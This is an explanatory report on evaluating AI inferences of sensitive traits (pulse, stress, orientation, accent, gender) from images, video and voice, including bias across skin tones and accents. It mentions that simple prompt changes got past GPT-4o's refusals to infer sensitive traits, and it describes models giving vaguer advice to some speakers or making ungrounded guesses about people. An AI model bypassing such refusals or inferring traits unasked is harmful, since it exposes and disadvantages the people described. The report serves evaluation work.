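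A second version of the instructions told the models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when they had no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. Most of the remaining guesses were that the author was highly educated, and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept guessing more than the others. This is an easy and effective way to stop a model from stating unsupported guesses. The new instructions both discouraged guessing and offered a way to abstain, so it is unclear which helped. A model that writes "Unknown" may also still give different people different advice.

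### The same request in a different voice

A paired-input test measures the effect on advice directly. It works like the pulse-editing test, except that the evaluator changes the speaker's voice or the face in the picture. If s(r, A) is the quality of the answer to request r in voice A, the effect of the voice over n requests is

Δ = (1/n) × Σ [s(r, A) − s(r, B)]

For example, if three requests score 4, 3 and 5 in one voice and 3, 3 and 4 in another, Δ is 2/3 of a point. Subtracting within each request removes the effect of some requests being harder than others.

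An evaluator can test for unrequested inferences by replacing the face in an image and keeping the clothes, background and question the same. In a 2023 example from OpenAI, testers asked an early version of GPT-4V to advise a woman in a picture, and it concentrated on body weight and body positivity. Repeating the test with a man or a thinner woman in the same scene could show whether the model was responding to her sex, her size or something else, which can't be determined from one picture.

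Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used voice cloning to produce 40 questions in six English accents, each with a male and a female voice, and with and without hesitations. Three speech models, LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, gave 2,880 replies in total. Gemini 3 Flash and a group of people then judged how helpful the replies were, without knowing which voice had asked. Replies to Eastern European accents tended to come last:

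| Judge and method | Result for Eastern European accents | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, scores from 1 to 5 | No significant effect of accent overall | 0.33 |
| Gemini, choice between two replies | 142 wins, 192 losses, 116 ties | 0.007 |
| Gemini, best and worst of six replies | Worst in 52 of 238 groups (about 40 expected by chance) | Above 0.37 |
| 18 people, best and worst of four replies | Less helpful than replies to US English | Below 0.001 |

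Accent explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the overall scores, but the human rankings suggest a larger effect. The statistical model that the researchers fitted to those rankings predicts that people would prefer a reply to a US voice over a reply to an Eastern European voice about 64% of the time.

The gap was widest for women. Replies to the Eastern European woman averaged 3.15 points, compared with 3.62 for the Southern British woman. Gemini gave a score of 1 or 2 to 41.7% of replies to the Eastern European woman and 25.0% of replies to the Southern British woman. Low-scoring replies were mostly vague and about half as long as the good ones, but seldom rude, so a user who received one would have no obvious reason to suspect unequal treatment.

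However, the study used only one cloned voice for each combination of accent and gender, so the result for "Eastern European women" comes from one woman's voice. If the 12 voices' average scores varied for reasons unrelated to accent or gender, a standard deviation of only 0.14 points would typically produce a gap of 0.47 points between the highest and lowest. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of accent and gender from those of the individual speaker or flaws in the synthetic speech. The rankings also aren't entirely consistent, since Gemini scored Southern British women highest, while people ranked Southern British accents fourth of six and Indian accents first.

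The p-value of 0.007 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose some of the scenarios because they had shown the largest gaps in the earlier scores, and each reply appeared in several comparisons.

Mishearing could also explain LFM2-Audio's gap between accents, which was the widest at 0.59 points. When the researchers asked it to transcribe the questions, its error rate was 57.4% for the Eastern European accents and 15.1% for the Southern British ones, though some of the errors occurred because it answered a question instead of transcribing it. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed every accent well, and Qwen3-Omni's gap was only 0.14 points.

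Before the main test, the researchers asked the models to name the accents. The models were right 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and answered "US English" 95% of the time. A model may therefore respond differently to an accent it can't name. If the gaps in helpfulness are real, an evaluator who only asked the models to identify accents would have concluded that there was no problem.

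Other voice studies find large differences between models. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) uses spoken questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Changing the speaker's gender or accent barely changed Qwen2-Audio's bias scores. With LLaMA-Omni, the speaker's gender significantly changed answers about gender identity, race and socioeconomic status, and accent also had significant effects.

A model may answer two voices differently for reasons other than the speaker's gender. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025), researchers converted male and female recordings into gender-neutral voices and checked the result with gender classifiers. The models' answers to the two sets of recordings still differed, and all the models still leaned towards men on stereotyped questions. The researchers suspect the cause is the component that turns speech into embeddings. They recommend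 comparing each speech model with the text model it is built on, which receives no sound.

A convincing paired test would therefore use many speakers per group, several answers to each recording and a plain transcript of each request. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) varied the language, accent and gender of spoken multiple-choice questions, as well as the order of the answer options. Option order provides a useful baseline, since an accent effect smaller than the effect of swapping options A and B may matter little in practice. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model gives some users vaguer advice.

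### What developers test and publish

OpenAI's early tests covered direct requests for inferences. For GPT-4V, testers collected questions such as "What is this person's personality type?", and OpenAI trained the model to refuse them. The model then refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal evaluation. OpenAI also scored the style of these refusals, and the share that were suitably short rose from 7.5% to 50%.

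For the 2023 report, OpenAI also did some testing of ability, measuring how often GPT-4V could choose the right gender, race or age for a face from five options. Accuracy was similar across demographic groups. OpenAI then added refusals for most such requests, but GPT-4V still answered nearly all of Xu and colleagues' questions about the age of people in photos.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded guesses, such as how intelligent a speaker is, but to answer questions about accent cautiously, for example by saying that the person sounds British. The share of requests that the model handled as intended rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. This figure doesn't separate wrongful refusals from ungrounded guesses. If each type of request made up half of the total, 84% could mean that the model refused every request for an ungrounded guess but also refused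 32% of the questions about accent and similar traits. It could also mean that the model answered all of those questions properly but made up facts about people in response to 32% of the other requests.

The 100% and 84% scores measure how the model replied, not what it could infer. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes to the prompt got past GPT-4o's refusals, and that the model then made sensitive inferences with "non-trivial accuracy". The scores also provide little evidence about unrequested inferences, because every prompt in these tests is a request for an inference.

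OpenAI ran a paired-input test on GPT-4o by converting written test questions into speech, using 27 voices from people in a wide range of countries and three of its own standard voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the diverse voices, and its refusals did not vary with the voice. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could understand many kinds of speaker. But the test questions have right answers, so the results don't show whether some speakers get less specific advice on a problem at work.

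Some reports from 2026 contain less on this subject than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that became ChatGPT's default in July. It gives scores for topics such as self-harm, illicit behaviour and emotional reliance, but not for ungrounded inference or sensitive traits. The "personal data" score might include some related requests. OpenAI lists the identification of sensitive traits among the subjects its testers explored, but doesn't publish a result.

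The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images, but has no separate score for inferring traits from a picture of a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on political bias, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. That benchmark, the written test on which VoiceBBQ is based, measures whether a model relies on stereotypes about groups mentioned in the text. None of the section headings in Anthropic's card mentions inferring traits from images.

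The companies may have run such tests without publishing them, and a model may handle these requests well even if its developer no longer reports a score. But outsiders can't tell from these 2026 reports whether the models are better than GPT-4o at avoiding ungrounded inferences, let alone whether they treat people differently based on unstated guesses.

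## How accurate the inferences are outside the laboratory

Most published error rates come from volunteers, usually filmed indoors in good light. People instead give general models video calls, phone clips and profile photos. Researchers have measured the resulting loss of accuracy best for pulse estimates. Their figures come from purpose-built networks, so they are only a rough guide to how well a general model might do with the same video.

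### The same network on different recordings

PhysNet, the pulse network that several of the systems above use or compare themselves with, has a mean absolute error of 0.56 beats per minute on the UBFC-rPPG dataset when it has trained on other recordings from that dataset. On MMPD, after training on three other datasets, its error is 12.65. Both figures come from Yang and colleagues, and it is tempting to read the gap as the cost of meeting unfamiliar recordings. But the two tests also use different videos:

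| PhysNet's training data | Error on UBFC-rPPG | Error on MMPD |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.56 | 9.36 |
| Three other datasets | 2.53 | 12.65 |

Unfamiliar recordings add 2 to 3 beats to the error, while moving from UBFC-rPPG to MMPD adds about 9 or 10, so most of the gap comes from MMPD being harder. This split is approximate because Yang and colleagues scored the upper row on chunks of about four seconds and the lower row on whole videos, where a pulse is usually easier to find.

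Training a model on the dataset it is tested on does not always reduce its error. On BUAA-MIHR, a dataset for studying low light, PhysNet's error was 14.27 after training on BUAA-MIHR itself and 4.99 after training on the other three datasets.

MMPD is a difficult dataset. According to *Robust and Generalizable Heart Rate Estimation via Deep Learning for Remote Photoplethysmography* (2025), its videos show 33 people sitting still, turning their heads, talking or walking, under four kinds of lighting and at a resolution of only 320 by 240 pixels. The 42 people in UBFC-rPPG sat in a controlled indoor setting. Movement and low resolution both weaken the signal, as does compression in other datasets. The method in *Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation with Clean Ground Truth for Evaluation* had an error of 0.22 on PURE, whose videos have no compression loss, and 13.1 on MAHNOB-HCI,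 whose videos are heavily compressed.

The datasets also contain few people. Yang and colleagues tested on the last 28% of UBFC-rPPG, which is about 12 people, and on the last tenth of PURE, which has only ten people, so the PURE result may describe a single face. Wang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) warn in *GVT2RPM* that heavily customised networks can fit the peculiarities of such small datasets. They adapted general video networks, designed to recognise actions, to read the pulse. This reduced the error on MMPD by 38.2% compared with earlier methods when the networks were trained on MMPD, but by only 9.5% when they were trained on other data.

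Camera position also affects accuracy. In *Camera Viewpoint Effects on Remote Photoplethysmography*, Oppelt, Venkata Raman and colleagues filmed 49 healthy adults with six cameras at once and ran eight published neural networks that estimate pulse on the videos. The best network had an error of 1.81 with its best frontal camera and 2.69 with its worst side camera. Among recordings with the least movement, the median error was 5.84 from the front and 7.40 from the side. They put the overall increase in error from front to side at about 20% to 27%, whether people moved a little or a lot.

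They also write that every network did better on frontal views, but their results include exceptions. RhythmFormer, trained on PURE, had an error of 9.29 from one frontal camera and 5.04 from one side camera. Training data often mattered more than camera angle. On frontal views, PhysNet's error was between 5.2 and 5.6 after training on PURE, between 11.2 and 12.0 after training on UBFC-rPPG, and about 19 to 21 after training on computer-generated faces. A poor result from one ready-made network is therefore weak evidence that a video contains no pulse signal.

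All 49 people sat facing forward in soft, even light. The *M3PD Dataset* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. Its clinic recordings show 47 heart patients, aged 60 on average, who each held a phone however they liked for about 30 seconds. Hands shook, some cameras pointed up from below, and many patients had irregular or weak pulses. Adding a video of the patient's fingertip from the phone's other camera, which a recorded video call doesn't include, reduced the heart-rate error by 22% to 30% compared with the best single-camera methods.

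### What a constant guess scores

Giving everyone the same plausible pulse already produces an error of only about 10 on several datasets. *Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation* includes a baseline that answers 75 for everyone:

| Dataset | Error of always answering 75 | Error of the paper's method, using whole videos |
|---|---|---|
| PURE | 17.6 | 0.22 |
| UBFC-rPPG | 13.7 | 1.98 |
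| COHFACE | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| MAHNOB-HCI | 9.71 | 13.1 |
| VIPL-HR | 9.16 | 9.88 |
| ECG-Fitness | 35.3 | 24.8 |

On MAHNOB-HCI, almost all the methods that need no training did worse than guessing a constant heart rate. The method improved on the constant guess by ten beats on ECG-Fitness, where people exercise, but did not improve on it at all on VIPL-HR, even though its error was much higher on ECG-Fitness (24.8) than on VIPL-HR (9.88).

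Newer methods sometimes have this problem too. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Similarity Indicators for Video-Based Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Fusion*, tested seven pulse methods on ten-second stretches of video from four datasets. On three of the datasets, the best method had an error between 5.5 and 7.3 and a correlation with the true pulse between 0.51 and 0.70, so its estimates clearly carried some information about the pulse. On StressID, where people did stressful tasks, the best error was 13.07 and the correlation was 0.06. A constant answer of about 79, chosen from other people's recordings, had an error of 13.13. The test included only five people from StressID, so this result may not hold for others.

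Nguyen and colleagues also found that the estimates cluster between 70 and 80. When the true pulse was below 60, the methods overestimated it by 6 to 34 beats on average, and when it was 90 or more, they underestimated it by 6 to 33. Several things could produce this pattern. For a model that learns to state a heart rate as a number, one cause is simple. If each video gives only a noisy reading, and both pulses and noise follow bell curves, the answer with the smallest expected error is

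estimate = average + k × (reading − average), where k = σ²(pulse) / [σ²(pulse) + σ²(noise)]

Here σ² is the variance. Suppose pulses average 75 with a standard deviation of 12, and the noise has a standard deviation of 24. Then k is 144/720, or 0.2. A person with a pulse of 110 gets an average estimate of 82, and a person with a pulse of 50 gets 70. The mean absolute error is 8.6, compared with 9.6 for always answering 75. The model gets a respectable score even though it gives a nearly normal estimate for almost everyone with an unusual pulse, the people who would interest a doctor or an employer. Plotting the estimates against the true values shows this problem, so an evaluator should report the correlation and the error at high and low pulses as well as the average error.

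Estimates of breathing rate were worse in the same experiments, although Verkruysse and colleagues could see breathing in the skin colour of volunteers who kept still. None of the ten methods produced estimates that correlated above 0.19 with the true rate. A constant guess of 12.5 breaths per minute was slightly more accurate than the average of all ten, and on COHFACE it was more accurate than every method. A ten-second stretch contains only one to three breaths, so there is very little to count. Individual methods did better with 30-second stretches, but their average was still no more accurate than the constant guess.

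Such results can easily look good by accident, because with ten estimates to choose from, one is usually close. When Nguyen and colleagues picked the closest of the ten estimates for each stretch of COHFACE, the error was only 0.90 breaths per minute. They then shuffled the estimates so that they no longer matched the video, picked the closest again, and got an error of 0.76.

The body sensor used as the reference can also be wrong. In 16 of 49 MAHNOB-HCI recordings, the supplied heart signal had no usable heartbeats, and Nguyen and colleagues had to switch to another electrode. A small error against a bad reference doesn't show that an inference is accurate, so new recordings need a second sensor or a manual check.

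### Shortcuts and sexual orientation

A model can also be accurate for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. It may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts an attribute in the available data but has no stable connection to it. For example, the marks of a portable X-ray machine helped networks guess a patient's race. The best-known dispute about inferring a sensitive attribute from faces is over shortcuts.

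In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of about 35,000 photos from a US dating website, all of white people who had described themselves as gay or straight. An existing face-recognition network turned each photo into an embedding, and a classifier learned to predict sexual orientation from the embeddings. The network was trained to recognise the same person in different photos, so the classifier was in effect a probe for an attribute the network had not been trained to encode. Given five photos each of one gay and one straight person, the classifier told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women, whereas human judges did little better than guessing.

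In *Author Note*, a long reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang describe what the classifier seemed to use. In the photos, gay men tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. The researchers connect these differences to a theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. But they also list differences in make-up and clothing. Lesbians wore less eye make-up, and straight men and lesbians wore baseball caps more often.

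Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that such choices could explain the result. For instance, the average straight woman in the study's composite pictures appears to wear eyeshadow. They also pointed to glasses and camera angle. A photo taken from below makes the jaw look larger and the forehead smaller, so habitually holding the phone low could create the appearance of the features that Wang and Kosinski attributed to hormones. According to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, their reanalysis found that the answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about personal presentation predicted orientation almost as well as the software did.

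Kosinski and Wang have several replies:

- The network had learned to recognise people despite changes in appearance, so it should concentrate on fixed features. This is weaker than it sounds, because someone who wears glasses in every photo is easier to recognise by them.
- The outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. This counts against make-up as the whole explanation, but a tilted camera changes the outline too.
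- The classifier did about as well on Facebook photos. That rules out a quirk of one website, though people probably present themselves in similar ways on both.
- A gay man whom software identifies by his glasses has lost his privacy just as surely as one whom it identifies by his jaw.

The last reply seems right, so much of the risk doesn't depend on the question of hormones. The cause still matters for predicting where the inference would work. A classifier that relies on bone structure might work on passport photos and in other countries, while one that relies on caps and camera angles could fail when fashions change or someone else takes the picture.

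Kosinski and Wang cite two successful replications with new data. In the first, from 2019, John Leuner used 20,910 photos from dating websites and reported an accuracy of 68% for men and 77% for women. Altering a person's glasses, make-up or head position did not change the predictions, which is evidence that the model was not simply relying on those features. But a model that saw only heavily blurred faces still scored 63% and 72%, so much of the signal remained without fine facial detail. Leuner left open how much of the signal came from anatomy and how much from grooming and lifestyle. Dawei Wang published the second replication in 2022 and, in the paper's title, attributed the result to "presentation in self-posted facial images". The replications make it likely that profile photos contain information about sexual orientation, but they do not show that the face itself does.

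Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to the whole approach because it removes the context from something inherently social. People choose how to look in a dating profile with a particular audience in mind, so a classifier trained on those profiles learns partly about that audience.

### Rare attributes

The figure of 91% comes from pairs with one gay and one straight person each, but real groups are rarely so balanced. Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. Among the 100 men scored highest by a classifier with an AUC of 0.91, 47 were gay, nearly seven times as many as expected from random selection, and 53 were straight. Nine of the ten highest-scoring men were gay, but limiting the list to those ten missed the other 61 gay men.

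For rarer attributes the numbers are worse. Suppose 2% of people have an attribute, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it detects 90% of those who have the attribute and clears 90% of those who don't. Among 10,000 people:

| | Have the attribute | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test says yes | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Test says no | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

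Only 180 of the 1,160 positive results are correct, or about 15.5%. The test classifies 90% of people correctly, which is worse than the 98% achieved by answering no for everybody. A positive result is still informative, because it raises the probability from 2% to 15.5%.

A second positive test would raise the probability further if its errors were independent of the first test's. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 90/10, or 9, so two independent positives turn starting odds of 2 to 98 into 162 to 98, a probability of about 62%. But two photos of the same person in the same glasses are not independent evidence, and neither are the outputs of two models that learned from the same web pages. Agreement among three such models may add almost no evidence.

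### From a correct pulse to a wrong conclusion

A model can correctly measure a heart rate of 104 beats per minute and still wrongly infer that the person is stressed. A chest strap can confirm the heart rate, but stress is an interpretation of it, and a better camera does little to improve that interpretation.

The StressID recordings show that pulse is only loosely related to stress. Although the people in them were doing tasks intended to cause stress, their pulse exceeded 90 in only 24% of the stretches that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. Their average pulse was about 80, compared with 70 to 74 in the other three test sets, and the standard deviation was 11 to 17 in every set. The sets come from different studies of different people, so this difference does not isolate the effect of stress. Even if it did, and calm people averaged 72 and stressed people 80, both with a standard deviation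 of 14, a randomly chosen stressed person would have a faster pulse than a randomly chosen calm person only about 66% of the time. Comparing people with their own resting pulse would work better, but a stranger's video seldom includes a resting pulse.

Measuring more bodily signals does not make inferences about emotion reliable. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions such as fear, anger and happiness and measured heart rate, sweating and similar responses with contact sensors. Many of the responses changed on average, but no emotion had a consistent pattern that set it apart from the others, and responses to the same emotion varied widely. A model that measured these responses perfectly from video would face the same limit. It could still guess emotions well from words and circumstances, but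 the pulse would then contribute little.

Some researchers hope to detect stress from heart-rate variability instead. Cameras measure variability much less reliably than average heart rate. *Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation* reports an average error in one common measure of variability of 15 milliseconds on the PURE dataset but 73 on VIPL-HR, which can exceed the variability itself. Averaging many beats partly cancels errors in heart rate, but every misplaced beat adds false variability.

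Inferring a lie from a person's pulse takes a further step, because people can lie calmly or tell the truth in fear. Suppose that 10% of job applicants lie about their experience, and that a perfectly accurate sensor detects a fast pulse in 60% of the liars and in 50% of the honest applicants, who are nervous about the interview. A fast pulse then raises the probability of a lie from 10% to just under 12%. An evaluator who checks only whether the model's heart rates match those from a chest strap would still give this system a perfect score.

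### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Wrong answers would do less damage if models reliably marked them as doubtful. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But a calibrated model may still be unable to distinguish people who have an attribute from those who don't. If 2% of people have the attribute, a model that gives everyone a 2% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated.

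Software can use the signal itself to score how trustworthy a pulse reading is, for example by measuring how far the strongest rhythm stands out from the noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that such scores help a little. Discarding the 30% of signal stretches with the worst scores reduced the heart-rate error by 12% to 25% more than discarding 30% at random. But the scores correlated only weakly with the actual errors, so many bad readings would still pass. One reason is that a clean rhythm from the wrong source, such as a nodding head, can also score well.

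Comparing several methods is another way to detect doubtful readings. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the final error averaged 1.19 beats per minute when all the networks roughly agreed, 6.66 when their answers fell into two groups and 11.81 when they fell into three. But Nguyen and colleagues gained nothing from giving more weight to methods that agreed with the rest, and always choosing the method that agreed most produced a 22% larger error than simple averaging did. The two results are compatible, because disagreement is a sign that a clip is difficult, and the majority may well be wrong about a difficult clip.

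Getting the same answer repeatedly is even weaker evidence of accuracy. PhysAgent, the system that Yang and colleagues built around a language model, reported the same heart rate in all three runs for 96.5% of clips, although its average error was about 4.5 beats per minute. The pulse networks gave the same estimates in each run, so the system could repeat their mistakes.

There is much less evidence about the confidence that general models express in words. Most benchmarks for photos and voices score whether an answer is right, not whether the model was suitably unsure of it. A phrase such as "her pulse is about 72" suggests a precision that the evidence may not support. When PhysNet was trained on other data and tested on MMPD, its root mean square error (a measure that gives large errors more weight) was 19.5 beats per minute. If errors of that size followed a bell curve, a range that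 contains the true pulse 90% of the time would have to extend about 32 beats in each direction. For an estimate of 72, that range would be 40 to 104, which few people would find useful.

An evaluator could test whether the model's stated uncertainty is accurate by asking for a 90% range with each answer and counting how often the true value falls inside it. The ranges should also be narrower for clear videos than for unclear ones. If the model gives the same range for a well-lit face and a dark, blurred one, it is probably just giving the normal range for adults.

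### The harm from wrong answers

Wrong inferences can still be dangerous, because many harms depend on what other people believe. Kosinski and Wang note that some countries punish same-sex relationships with death. A straight man whom software labels as gay is in danger there too, and he may be unable to prove the label wrong. For some other harms, a less accurate model is safer, because a blackmailer needs a real secret and a stalker needs the right address.

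A test can also wrongly flag more people than it correctly flags. In the example of the attribute held by 2%, the test flags 180 people correctly and 980 incorrectly. If an employer quietly rejects everyone flagged, more than five sixths of the people rejected don't have the attribute. The test's poor accuracy would protect them only if the employer discovered it, and an employer who never interviews the rejected applicants has no way to do so.

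## Differences in error between groups of people

An average error can hide large differences in error between groups of people. For pulse readings, the best-documented difference is between people with light and dark skin. The likely causes are melanin (the pigment that makes skin dark), a shortage of dark-skinned people in training data, and the way cameras set their exposure. Researchers describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale (I to VI, from lightest to darkest) or the Monk scale (1 to 10).

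### Why dark skin gives a weaker signal

Melanin lies in the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, so light passes through it on the way to the blood vessels and again on the way back. According to *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring*, melanin absorbs 100 to 1,000 times more light than the dermis, the layer beneath.

Chari, Kabra and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse R-PPG*, worked out what this does to the pulse signal. In simplified form, let T be the share of light that gets through the epidermis and D the share that the dermis sends back. The camera then receives R = T² × D. A heartbeat changes D by ΔD, so the relative change in the light is

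ΔR / R = (T² × ΔD) / (T² × D) = ΔD / D

Melanin doesn't change the percentage by which a heartbeat darkens skin, but it reduces the light that reaches the camera, so the camera records a smaller change from dark skin. For example, suppose a heartbeat darkens skin by 0.6%, and two faces under the same lamp have average green values of 150 and 50. The heartbeat changes the first value by 0.9 and the second by 0.3.

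The camera's noise shrinks less than the pulse signal does on the darker face. Noise from the random arrival of light falls only with the square root of brightness, and noise from the electronics does not fall at all. The pulse is therefore 1.7 to 3 times weaker relative to the noise, and software would have to average 3 to 9 times as many pixels to compensate.

Chari and colleagues conclude that camera noise, rather than biology, causes most of the gap. If so, brighter light or a longer exposure should reduce it. But melanin doesn't weaken the shine on the skin's surface. In the example, the shine from a turn of the head would be three times as large relative to the pulse on the darker face as on the lighter one. A longer exposure would amplify the shine and the pulse equally, so it wouldn't change that ratio.

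Automatic exposure can widen the gap, because a camera that adjusts to a bright window leaves the face in front of it dark. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi note in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* that very light skin can exceed the range of the camera sensor, and a pixel already at its maximum value cannot show a pulse. To separate exposure from the other causes, an evaluator could film the same people at several exposures, including one that makes every face equally bright.

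Results from wearable sensors also suggest a physical cause. In *Robust Prediction of Cardiorespiratory Signals from a Multimodal Physiological System*, a green-light sensor on the upper arm was second in accuracy only to an electrocardiogram (ECG) for people with light and medium skin, but it had the largest error of any sensor for people with dark skin. Skin tone affected infrared light less and did not affect the ECG, which uses no light.

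### Thin training data

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Type and Gender* (Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan, 2020) was the first analysis to combine several datasets, and used 417 videos of 73 people. With the classical method CHROM, the mean absolute error in heart rate was between 2.1 and 4.2 beats per minute for Fitzpatrick types I to V and 13.6 for type VI. The type VI figure comes from only four videos of two people, so it suggests a possible problem but is not a reliable estimate.

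Nowara and colleagues also tested a neural network whose main training data included nobody of type V or VI. Its pulse signal was 2 to 3 decibels clearer than that of POS for types II to IV, but almost 5 decibels worse for type VI. Both methods did badly on type VI, as expected if melanin weakens the signal, but the network's performance dropped much more. Thin training data is a likely reason, though two people are too few to confirm it.

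Three datasets commonly used to study camera-based pulse measurement still consist mainly of white participants. Bondarenko and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that 26% used UBFC-rPPG, 17% used PURE and 11% used COHFACE.

A change that improves results for light-skinned people can worsen them for others. Chari and colleagues recorded 54 people with phones. When they averaged the whole face, the error was 3.9 beats for light skin, 4.1 for medium and 6.2 for dark. They then tried a common refinement that gives more weight to the parts of the face with the clearest apparent pulse. The error fell by 0.08 for light skin but rose by 0.31 for medium and 1.04 for dark. When the signal is weak, the clearest rhythm on the face may well be noise. On a dataset of mostly light-skinned people, the refinement would have looked like a small improvement.

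Radar is a useful comparison because it detects chest movement regardless of skin colour. *CardiacMamba* (2026) reports the gap in error between light-skinned and dark-skinned people on EquiPleth, a dataset of 91 people recorded simultaneously with a camera and radar. The gap was 5.0 beats for CHROM and 2.2 for PhysNet, which both use video, and 1.3 for a radar method. *Radar-APLANC* (2025) attributes the larger gaps in video methods to dark skin reflecting less light. Only 14 of the 91 people had dark skin, so the radar gap might be due to chance or to other differences between the groups.

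### Google's study of phone users

The largest study of these differences is Google's test of the phone system that Sood reported on. *Nature* published the study in June 2026. *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026) describes more than 350,000 video clips from nearly 700 people, at least a third of whom had dark skin.

In the daily-life part of the study, 231 people installed an app on their own phones and used them normally for eight days. After each face unlock, the app recorded 8-second clips of the face, an average of 231 a day, while a chest strap recorded an ECG. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate heart rate and a confidence score, and the system withheld low-confidence readings. They then tested the system on 101 people whose videos they had not used in development.

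The errors below are the published percentages. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the study, gives the group sizes and the shares of clips with a valid reading. Teasley and Poh confirm the order of these shares but give no figures.

| Skin tone (Monk scale) | People | Error (MAPE) in daily life | Clips with a valid reading, daily life | Clips with a valid reading, laboratory |
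|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1–4) | 37 | 5.04% | 58% | 93% |
| Medium (5–7) | 27 | 5.12% | 45% | 80% |
| Dark (8–10) | 37 | 7.84% | 25% | 45% |

The laboratory test used other people and grouped them by Fitzpatrick type.

The researchers decided in advance that each group's error must be below 10% and within 5 percentage points of everyone else's. The system met both targets, but the second was generous, since an extra 5 points would roughly double the light-skinned group's error. Liao and colleagues estimated the difference between the dark-skinned group and everyone else at 2.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 4.70, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

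Google also tested 15 other published models, and each missed the 10% target for at least one group. Part of that comparison used only the clips on which Google's system was confident, which could favour that system. But in the laboratory test, Google's system was more accurate even before it withheld any readings.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people in the three groups may have had different phones, lighting or activity levels in daily life. The laboratory results make it less likely that these differences explain the whole gap, and they show that lighting mattered more for dark skin. The system gave valid readings for 94% to 98% of clips of light-skinned people at rest under each of the five kinds of light. For the dark-skinned group, the share was 61% under fluorescent light, 40% under incandescent light and 33% in natural light. Liao and colleagues point out that incandescent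 lamps emit little green light, which may explain why the error was also highest under those lamps, but this does not explain the low share in natural light.

### How abstention can hide a gap

The system's errors look fairly even partly because it left out three quarters of the clips of dark-skinned people. For example, suppose a system has an error of 4% on clear clips and 24% on noisy ones, and that 80% of clips are clear in group A but only 30% are in group B.

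| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error if the system answers every clip | 8% | 18% |
| Error if it answers only clear clips | 4% | 4% |
| Coverage if it answers only clear clips | 80% | 30% |

Abstaining removes the 10-point gap in error, but the system is no better at making inferences about people in group B. The difference now appears only in coverage, the share of cases the system answers.

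Google's researchers also used the confidence cutoff to keep errors similar across groups. Using data from 48 people who were not in the final test, they looked for a cutoff that kept each group's error below 8% and the gap between any two groups below 3 points. On the 101 new people, the highest group error was 7.84% and the largest gap was 2.80 points. This use of the cutoff is reasonable for a health app, because a missing reading does less harm than a wrong one, but it means the error figures partly reflect the choice of cutoff.

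Letting a model abstain can also widen the gap between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers decline their least confident cases. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more cases. The classifier had learned to associate hair colour with gender, so it was confidently wrong about people who did not fit the pattern. A pulse network could make a similar mistake if it confidently reported a lamp's flicker as the pulse whenever the real pulse was too weak to find.

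Filtering out low-confidence readings discards many accurate ones, even when the confidence scores work well. Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*, tested a classical method on 10-second windows from five datasets. Of all its readings, 84.8% were within 5 beats of the true pulse. Withholding the least confident 20% raised that share to 93.4% of the remaining readings. These made up about 75% of all windows, so about half of the withheld readings had also been accurate.

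An evaluator should therefore report these figures together for each group:

- the coverage
- the error on the clips that the system answered
- the error when the system has to answer every clip
- the share of all clips that received an accurate answer
- the error of a constant guess for the same people

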